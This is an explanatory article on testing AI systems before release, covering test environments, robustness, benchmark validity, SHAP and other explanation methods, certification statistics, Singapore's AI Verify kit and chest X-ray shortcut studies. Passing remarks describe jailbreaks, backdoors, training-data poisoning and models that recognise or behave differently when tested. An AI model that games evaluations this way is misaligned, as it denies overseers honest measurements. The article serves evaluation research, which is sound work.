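# Testing AI systems in controlled environments and checking their explanations before release

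## What is tested, what is explained and what a certificate claims

Testing an AI system in a controlled environment means running it before release in a setting where the tester controls its inputs, tools and contact with the outside world, and recording what it does. Checking its explanations means finding out why it produces its outputs. Makers, buyers and regulators use both to decide whether a system is fit for use, and sometimes to certify it, which means formally stating that it meets certain requirements under certain conditions. The systems range from image classifiers that look for disease in X-rays to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or operate other software.

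A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can sometimes prove that it does what it should. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which get their behaviour from training, a process that automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the weights) until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can work out from the training alone what the finished network will do with a new input, so people have to measure its behaviour. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, warn that a network may get an input wrong even if that input lies among three or four others that it handles correctly.

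A capability test measures what a system can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), advice from the company that makes the Claude language models, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A model may be able to explain how to make a poison but refuse to do so. A capability test would detect the ability, and a safety evaluation would detect the refusal.

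### Controlled environments

The least realistic environment is a held-out dataset, which consists of examples that the developers kept out of training. The tester runs the system on these examples, compares each output with the known right answer and counts the errors. The tester controls nearly everything, and another laboratory can run the same examples next year. But the system's output never affects its next input. This matters a good deal for a self-driving car, because drifting left changes its view of the road a second later.

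A simulator supplies the missing feedback by computing how the surroundings respond to each action. The tester can stage a child running into the road a thousand times without putting anyone at risk, but has to trust the physics and human behaviour programmed into the simulator. Simulated users raise the same problem in chatbot tests. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who study how AI affects its users, recommends checking simulated users against real usage patterns.

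A software sandbox contains real software: an actual operating system, actual tools, perhaps a copy of a company's network, behind barriers that keep the AI system away from everything else. Here a language model can do things that no one scripted, which is the attraction. It also means that two runs rarely go the same way, that someone has to read long records to find out what happened, and that the test is only as safe as the barriers. (Regulators also use the word "sandbox" for a supervised trial of a product.)

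In shadow use, the system works beside professionals on live cases, but nobody acts on its output. The inputs are now real, so the tester cannot choose or repeat them. Rare dangerous cases may never occur, and the right answer may not be known until weeks later, if at all. Shadow use also cannot show how seeing the system's output affects a doctor's judgement. A supervised trial, in which the doctor sees the output and can overrule it, does test this, but it exposes patients to some of the system's errors.

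Vehicle regulators have decided to combine test environments. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, describes a United Nations working group's scheme of audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions, and ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* adds monitoring after the vehicle is in service. Nobody can define and recreate all the conditions of a whole city's traffic, but a simpler component can need fewer test environments. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, point out that manufacturers can test air bags in a laboratory because engineers can define and recreate the conditions an air bag will meet.

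### Robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing correctly when its inputs or conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word means little until someone specifies robustness *of what* and *to what*. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs stable precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless. A shop trying to catch thieves may care more about recall, the share of thieves that the detector flags, and accept false alarms. A system's precision can stay stable while its recall drops sharply, or the reverse.

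Natural corruption, such as noise, blur, fog on a lens or typing errors, is the easiest to test of the things a system must withstand. The tester adds it to clean inputs in measured amounts and tracks the drop in accuracy.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives later, in a test or in use. Held-out examples often come from the same source as the training data, so testing on them will not reveal the shift. For example, images from a new hospital may all be sharp but still differ from the training images because the hospital uses a different scanner model and radiation dose and treats patients with other conditions. Adding noise to old images will not reproduce these differences, so the tester needs data from the new hospital. Tamponi and colleagues group corruption and shift together as "natural robustness" because both arise without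 anyone intending them, but the work needed to check them differs greatly.

In a deliberate attack, an adversary searches for the particular change that makes the system fail. A network that tolerates a great deal of random noise may still fail when given a much smaller alteration computed for the purpose. The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round the model's refusals. Attackers can also act earlier, by corrupting the training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. *Statement 28* of the Australian government's guidance for its agencies covers both routes. Agencies "must" carry out stress tests and fault injection (causing failures on purpose), but adversarial testing is only something they "should" do. How much protection from attack matters depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues consider it crucial for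 a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist's forecasting model.

### Construct validity

All these tests produce scores, but a score can be accurate without measuring what the test's makers intended. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. According to Anthropic's November 2026 advice, when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

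One case in that advice is a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. The user means no harm, but the risk of accidental harm is high. If an evaluator scored safety by counting refusals, the test would measure the model's reluctance to answer. A model that refused every question about doses would get full marks, even though a parent with a feverish child would be left to guess. In its guidance on wellbeing, Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to count both harmful compliance and overrefusal. It also tells them not to test a model through its programming interface if the claim is about a consumer chatbot.

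The fault is common. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance and 79% reduced safety to pass or fail, without regard to severity. It also criticises treating refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes. Halving a toxicity score, for example, need not halve the harm. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found similar weaknesses well beyond safety. Its first recommendation is to define the phenomenon being measured.

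People can draw too broad a conclusion from even a well-made test. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives an example from biology. If a model spots errors that testers have inserted into published laboratory protocols, that does not show it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The two abilities may overlap, but it would take another test to find out.

### Explanations

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) lists the main methods. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the output. Integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one. SHAP treats the features as players in a game and scores them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff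 among players.

A loan model with two inputs, income and postcode, might score an average applicant at 40. For one particular applicant, it gives 60 with only the real income, 50 with only the real postcode, and 90 with both. Income adds 20 points if it goes in first and 40 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Postcode adds 10 or 30, so its Shapley value is 20. Together they account for the 50 points between this applicant and the average. The method's weakness is that the analyst has to substitute something for the postcode to find out what the model does "without" it, and a different substitute gives different scores.

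Language models can also state their own reasons, either in a chain of reasoning written before the answer or in an account given afterwards. Researchers can also examine a model's internals. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes an input, and researchers can look for patterns in them that go with a particular concept. A pattern may be present without affecting the output, so a careful researcher then alters it and checks whether the output changes. Reading activations can reveal things the model does not write down, such as evaluation awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines as the ability to recognise when one is being tested.

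An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable to people and faithful if it describes what the system actually computed. Telling the loan applicant that income decided the matter is plausible, but it leaves out two fifths of what moved the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that fluent, persuasive explanations can hide the faults an inspector is looking for, such as reliance on a spurious correlation. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that an attribution heat map may not be a true explanation either and ask for separate validation.

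Validating an explanation is hard because no one can directly observe the decision process and compare the two. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and the results for language models' stated reasons are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict what the first will do. Explanations from every model in the study helped, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. In this test, size helped only up to a modest level of ability, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

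*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is sceptical of asking models to explain themselves, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no access to information about that process, and because the request may itself alter the decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change of framing shifted what models said about their internal state while the functional state stayed fixed. These findings can all be true together. Stated reasons carry some information about how a model will behave, which is useful to a tester, although about two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong even for the best models. If a model can find the edit that flips its answer, that shows that the edit matters but not how the model reached the answer.

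An inspector's access to the system determines which of these checks they can run. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. White-box testing uses the weights, the gradients (how the output responds to small changes) or the activations, and some authors call a partial view of these grey-box. One version of SHAP needs only inputs and outputs but is slow. The faster version needs gradients, and reading internals needs activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs and documents. It notes that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, and safeguards around a released model can hide its underlying capabilities.

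### Certificates and the limits of counting

A certificate for an X-ray classifier might state that it misses at most 5% of pneumonias, in adults, on two named types of scanner, with 95% confidence. This statement combines a requirement, a range of conditions (which engineers call the operational design domain) and a level of confidence, and it is of little use if any of them is missing. Nessler and colleagues want the range described precisely enough for an outside engineer to draw random cases from it, including details such as the camera's resolution and the patient's position. They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because once a set exists, some knowledge of it will influence training and the score will no longer predict performance on new cases.

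*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can hold a certificate for this standard without anyone having assessed a particular product.

The level of confidence comes from counting, and counting has a limit that anyone can work out. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that chance at one in twenty:

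(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. A hundred trials without failure therefore put the rate below about 3%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Anthropic suggests the same minimum sizes for wellbeing evaluations, a hundred items for complex conversations and a thousand for single questions.

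Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driving. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths, which by the same formula was too few to rule out a death rate 200 times the human one. Injuries are far more frequent, so a few million miles would be enough to make the same comparison for injury rates.

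The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions in use match those in the test, and that the system does not change. All three assumptions can fail for AI systems. A thousand test prompts that are rewordings of fifty do not amount to a thousand independent trials. Conditions no longer match the test when the system is used in a new hospital, when an attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random, or when the model behaves differently because it detects a test. An update to the weights produces a new system, so strictly the count of trials restarts from zero.

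In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only a hundred cars. Jones argued that a hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting a hundred thousand cars on public roads is already a release, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could show before release.

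Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, granted in a reply Jones quoted that the assumptions are normally wrong, but said that a claim that fails even when they hold is certainly too optimistic. He and Bev Littlewood had made a similar argument about airliners in 1993. For a bound of one accident in a billion flying hours, the flying that manufacturers could do before certification added almost nothing to the confidence they already had. By the 3/n rule, supporting that bound would take three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Confidence after a safe run depends heavily on confidence before it, which has to rest on knowledge of how the system is built and why it works. For a neural network, an explainability check is one of the few sources of such knowledge, and it helps only as far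 as the explanation is faithful.

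## AI Verify: robustness and explanation tests in one software kit

Singapore's AI Verify is a free software kit that runs a robustness test and an explanation test on the same model and puts both results in one report. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it with the country's data protection commission in May 2022 and published the code in June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA.

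### From model file to report

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the user first designs the report by arranging charts on a canvas or choosing a ready-made template. The software then prompts the user for the inputs those charts need. For a credit model, these are the trained model saved as a file, a table of test applicants and the right answer for each one. All the tests are black-box. The company's staff also answer 85 questions across 11 checklists about how they built and manage the system, and cite documents as evidence. The software then combines the charts and checklists into a PDF.

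The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report, made with mock data, for a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. Its summary page lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished the fairness, explainability and robustness tests, not that the model passed them. Of the 85 process checks, the company answered yes to 32, no to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

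One of the "no" answers is to the only check on explainability, which asks whether the company prefers models that can explain their decisions or that people can interpret by default. Going by its file name, the model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability and is among the easiest kinds of model to interpret. This mismatch means little in a mock report, but a real report could contain the same one because staff fill in the checklists separately from the tests.

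### Perturbed tables and corrupted images

The AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* describes the boundary attack that the kit uses to test robustness on tabular data. The software adds enough noise to an input to make the model get it wrong, then gradually removes the noise for as long as the model stays wrong. The result resembles the original input but lies just past the point where the model's answer changes. The software then compares the model's accuracy on the original and perturbed data. In the sample report, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%, a drop of 24.08 percentage points. The accompanying text calls the drop large and suggests adding noise to the training data.

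Those figures are hard to interpret. On a yes-or-no question, you can be right at least half the time by always giving the more common answer, so a model with 50% accuracy was already doing no better than that. The toolbox also outputs only the two accuracies and the numbers of successful and failed perturbations, not the size of the noise. Almost any model will fail with enough noise, and the same 24-point drop could come from changing incomes by 1% or by 90%.

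*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a robustness claim has to state the condition, such as a type of noise at a given severity, and an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum accuracy. The sample report gives neither a severity nor an acceptance criterion for its figure.

The foundation urges caution when using the attack on tables, because it was designed for images and this use is "not well-tested". The toolbox starts from salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The equivalent for a loan applicant would be to set income or age to an extreme value, and the result may not describe anyone who would apply.

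A gentler test for image models involves no attacker. The AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* lists 19 kinds of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, digital changes such as compression or tilt, and weather (rain, fog and snow). The software applies each kind at five levels of severity and reports the model's accuracy each time, producing 95 figures. A developer can see how accuracy changes as fog gets thicker, for example, but still has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

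However, the kit has no explanation test for image models. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists all three of the kit's explanation methods for tabular data only. The kit can therefore run both robustness and explanation tests on the same model only when the model uses tabular data, and that is the kind of data for which the foundation has the least confidence in the robustness attack.

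### SHAP, partial dependence and accumulated local effects

The sample report explains the credit model with SHAP, the Shapley-value method. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.2 with no information about them, 0.5 given only their income, 0.3 given only their debt, and 0.9 given both.

- Income adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it comes after debt. The average is 0.45.
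- Debt adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes after income. The average is 0.25.

The two values add up to 0.7, the whole change from 0.2 to 0.9. On their own, the two features add only 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 comes from their interaction, because this income and this debt are worse together, and the Shapley method splits it equally, 0.15 to each. Someone who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 cannot tell that the features interact.

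For a model with d features, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the general formula for the value of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only those features. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always one half. The sample credit model has eight features, so each one needs 128 sets, which a computer can easily handle. With 30 features there would be more than 500 million sets per feature, so the software has to sample.

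SHAP leaves out someone's debt by substituting debts from other people's records and averaging the model's predictions. The 0.5 in the example is the average risk the model assigns to imaginary applicants with this person's income and other people's debts.

To summarize the whole model, the kit ignores whether each applicant's SHAP values are positive or negative and combines their sizes across all applicants. The sample report's chart has eight bars: loan amount, income, age, gender, race, home ownership, prior count and loan interest. According to the advice beneath it, the company can disclose these factors to stakeholders or, if they are confidential, group them into vaguer categories. A Shapley value measures how much a feature moved the output, so it cannot show whether a lender should be using race at all. Without the signs, the chart also cannot show which group the model rates as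 riskier. The kit's fairness test compares error rates between groups, but in the sample report the user selected only gender.

A Shapley value also doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant changed something. In the example, debt had a Shapley value of 0.25, but replacing this person's debt with other people's debts while keeping their income the same lowers the predicted risk from 0.9 to 0.5, a change of 0.4. Paying off the debt completely might change the output by a different amount. Even if the output falls, the applicant may be no more likely to repay, for example if they cleared a bank debt by borrowing from a cousin.

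A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. To plot the effect of income, for example, the software sets everyone's income to $20,000, leaves the rest of their data unchanged and averages the predictions, then repeats this at $25,000, $30,000 and so on. Because income and loan size usually rise together, some of the resulting records combine a very low income with a very large loan. The average includes the predictions for these records, even though the training data may have contained none like them.

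Accumulated local effects largely avoid this. The software takes only the applicants who earn between $20,000 and $25,000, predicts each one's risk with income set to each end of that band, and averages the differences. It does the same for each following band and adds up the averages. If predicted risk falls by 0.05 in one band, 0.03 in the next and 0.01 in the one after, the curve falls by 0.09 across the three. Like partial dependence, this is an average and can hide opposite effects. If a higher income raised the prediction for half the applicants and lowered it equally for the rest, both curves would be flat.

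### No pass mark, and no test of stability

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* states that the kit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". Instead, the kit checks whether a company's system performs as the company claims. This is reasonable, because a drop in accuracy that is tolerable in a film recommender may be unacceptable in a loan model, and a single threshold for both would be arbitrary. But it means the company both runs the test and judges the result. A finished report does not certify the model or show that it complies with the law.

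The kit also doesn't calculate SHAP values for the perturbed applicants, although this test would be easy to add. Each test is a separate plugin. The SHAP plugin uses only the original applicants, and the robustness plugin measures only accuracy on the perturbed ones. A model could therefore keep its accuracy under noise while its SHAP values changed completely, and neither chart would show the change.

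Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, measured both properties on the same models. They trained three kinds of neural network on three tabular datasets and scored the robustness of the predictions and the stability of the SHAP values under perturbation, each from 0 to 1. On a set of German credit records, the predictions scored between 0.61 and 0.91 and the explanations between 0.13 and 0.33. The two scores use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't mean much. But the network with the least robust predictions had the most stable explanations. On the other two datasets, the predictions scored about 0.99 and the explanations 0.20 at most. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a good robustness score does not guarantee stable explanations.

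In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) similarly ran three concept bottleneck models on clean and corrupted copies of the same photographs. Such a model first scores an image on a list of concepts that people can inspect, then chooses a label from those scores alone, so every prediction comes with its explanation. At the harshest level of corruption on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, average accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%, and the leading concept changed in 82–91% of images.

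Some of that change is appropriate, because a faithful explanation has to change when noise makes a model mislabel a cockatoo as an egret. But the leading concept stayed the same in only 9–18% of images, while the models still labelled 27–35% correctly. So for each model, at least 14% of the images had the right label but a different leading concept.

A monitor can miss this kind of instability. In one of the three models, the overall size of the concept scores changed by less than 0.1% even though their order was scrambled. Measuring the instability can also help improve accuracy. When the researchers dropped the least stable concepts and retrained the last step, accuracy on moderately corrupted ImageNet images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points, whereas dropping the same number at random never helped.

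A cleaner comparison uses only inputs that the model still gets right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for two models that classify recordings of brain activity. Under strong noise, the attribution maps became more diffuse on two datasets of real and imagined movement but changed little on a third. The maps' stability seems to depend on the task, so a developer would have to measure it for each one.

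Any such measurement needs a baseline, because SHAP values can change between runs even when the model and the input stay the same. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and the same loan applicant, using a sample of 100 background records, as is common in SHAP's own tutorials. In one case where the model confidently refused a loan, the first run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main factors, and the second gave savings, checking account and credit history. On a larger credit dataset, with one type of neural network, the top feature differed between two runs 43% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

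Using a more stable method can make explanations less accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background records into clusters made the runs agree with one another. For a decision tree, though, the top three differed substantially from a reference calculated with all the records in 89% of the explanations made with clusters, against 6% with random sampling. Clustering would therefore score better than random sampling in a kit that measured only stability.

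Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, two models can predict equally well although one relies more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, a stable ranking has to give the same order for both, and a complete ranking has to put one feature above the other. Caraker and colleagues confirmed the proof with the proof-checking software Lean.

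They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it meant declaring some features tied. However, the average describes the whole set of retrained models rather than the single model the lender uses.

The problem is smaller when one feature dominates. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit-card default, and the customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 and second in the other four. Features in the middle of the ranking varied in position from model to model. A lender could reasonably rely on the top of such a ranking, but should be careful about telling a customer that the fourth factor mattered more than the fifth.

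### The move to generative applications

In 2023 the kit could not test generative AI, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* still describes its explanation and robustness tests as being for traditional models. In February 2025 Singapore's IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test chatbots and other applications built on language models. It paired 17 organisations that had such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the testers examined the whole application, including its documents, databases and filters, and not just the language model. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them with a limited group of users, so most of this was not pre-release testing.

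Accuracy was the main concern, in 15 of the 17 cases. Robustness had several meanings. For the anti-money-laundering assistant of the software firm Tookitaki, the testing firm Resaro introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries. This is close to what the old kit did to loan applicants. For an email generator at Standard Chartered bank, robustness meant repeatability, measured by how similar the drafts were when the input stayed the same. Repeatability is hardly an issue with a logistic regression, which gives the same answer every time, but a language model's answers can vary even without any noise in the input.

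Test data caused the most trouble, because 13 of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or generating realistic and relevant examples. Most testers ended up with a few hundred cases. By the 3/n rule, 300 cases without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%, which is weak assurance for a hospital. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, but it would actually take about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

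Marking the answers was also difficult, because a summary can be bad in many ways. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps is useless even if the rest is good. Most testers had another language model judge the answers and checked a sample of its verdicts against those of human experts. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC points out in the same report that the judge's own reasoning is opaque, which makes its decisions hard to audit.

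The pilot did not include explanations among the risks it tested. The closest risk was inadequate transparency towards users, which was tested in one application. SHAP can be applied to words, and a British medical sandbox tried it on clinical text, but the pilot's report does not list it among the testers' methods. The report's advice is to "look under the hood", meaning to check an application's intermediate steps.

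Changi General Hospital, for example, had an application that read patients' reports, extracted the key facts and recommended follow-up based on medical guidelines. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then also checked the extracted facts and ran them through the guidelines' decision tree to see what recommendation should follow. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the developer knows to look at the step that applies the guidelines. This is probably more useful for finding faults than a SHAP chart. However, it does not explain why the language model misread a report, and in four of the 17 cases the testers could not trace the intermediate steps in enough detail.

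The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. According to IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the scheme introduces companies to testers, who run the tests in their own or the company's systems. The name is misleading, since the scheme provides neither a closed software environment nor a trial supervised by a regulator. The company publishes a case study of the methods, but the results stay confidential, and IMDA sees them only if the participants ask it to. Regulators may observe but are not expected to approve the application.

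The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. These applications included a chatbot that gives junior doctors guidance on dosage and another that offers children emotional support. According to the foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025), the software firm Fourtitude and its tester, Dynamo AI, had to adapt the filters of a customer-service chatbot to religious, royal, political and racial sensitivities, and concluded that companies cannot "copy-paste" such safeguards.

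Singapore has since moved a little closer to setting standards. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* includes voluntary guidance on how to decide what scores are good enough. In May 2026 the government also announced an accreditation programme, which will recognise competent testing firms but not certify the applications they test. The governance checklists, which IMDA extended to generative AI in May 2025, have grown from 85 checks to 106, but still include only one on explainability.

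## Chest X-ray classifiers: shortcuts that tests and heat maps missed

AI Verify cannot explain an image model, but researchers were trying to do so with saliency maps, also called heat maps, long before it existed. Chest X-ray classifiers were a hard test for these maps because some classifiers scored well on held-out images but much worse on images from other hospitals. The main studies date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks designed in the 2010s, so their scores do not describe the products on sale now. An inspector could still apply the studies' methods to a newer classifier.

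### Pneumonia at three hospitals

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and test sets, so a network could not score well by recognising patients from training.

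The study measured each network by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
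| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, higher than on either hospital's images alone, even though the pool only combined those same images. It could raise its pooled score by telling the hospitals apart, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did.

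The size of that gain follows from where the images came from. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If someone ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at any of them, how often would they be right? For a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. In another quarter of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this ranking on the test images and got 0.861.

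The difference would be large for a hospital that wanted to screen patients. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonias, the jointly trained network raised false alarms on 29% of the pooled X-rays without pneumonia and 77% of the Indiana X-rays without pneumonia.

To test whether a network could recognise a hospital from an X-ray, the team trained one only for that task. It correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. A heat map showed that one of its cues was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because the network could identify the hospital from many parts of the image. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95%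 certainty.

Using X-rays from a single hospital would not have prevented shortcuts either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

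To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on outside images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, which made the hospital a stronger cue, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

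This experiment is the study's best evidence because the plain comparison between hospitals has two weaknesses. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the jointly trained network's true AUC there could plausibly be between 0.745 and 0.885. The hospitals also labeled images differently. At Mount Sinai, an image was labeled positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. But the labels also differed in the evenly divided set, where the network's performance barely dropped in Indiana.

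### Why a random split hides a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no lasting link to that answer. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 X-rays, half of them with a metal token in the corner. Pneumonia shows in 80% of the images with a token and 10% of those without. A network that relies only on the token, labeling an image "pneumonia" whenever one is present, is right 85% of the time.

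If the developers set aside 2,000 images at random for testing, about 80% of those with a token will show pneumonia, as will about 10% of those without one, the same as in the training images. The network will again be right about 85% of the time. A larger test set would only make that estimate more precise. At a hospital that puts a token on every X-ray, the same network would classify every patient as having pneumonia.

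External validation means testing on data from places that contributed nothing to training. It can expose a classifier's reliance on cues specific to the training hospitals, but not on cues that hospitals share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at many hospitals, yet miss the condition in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. A theorem about tests of outputs generalizes this problem.

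A classifier can also perform worse on new patients at the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran to January 2022.

### COVID-19 and the worst possible dataset

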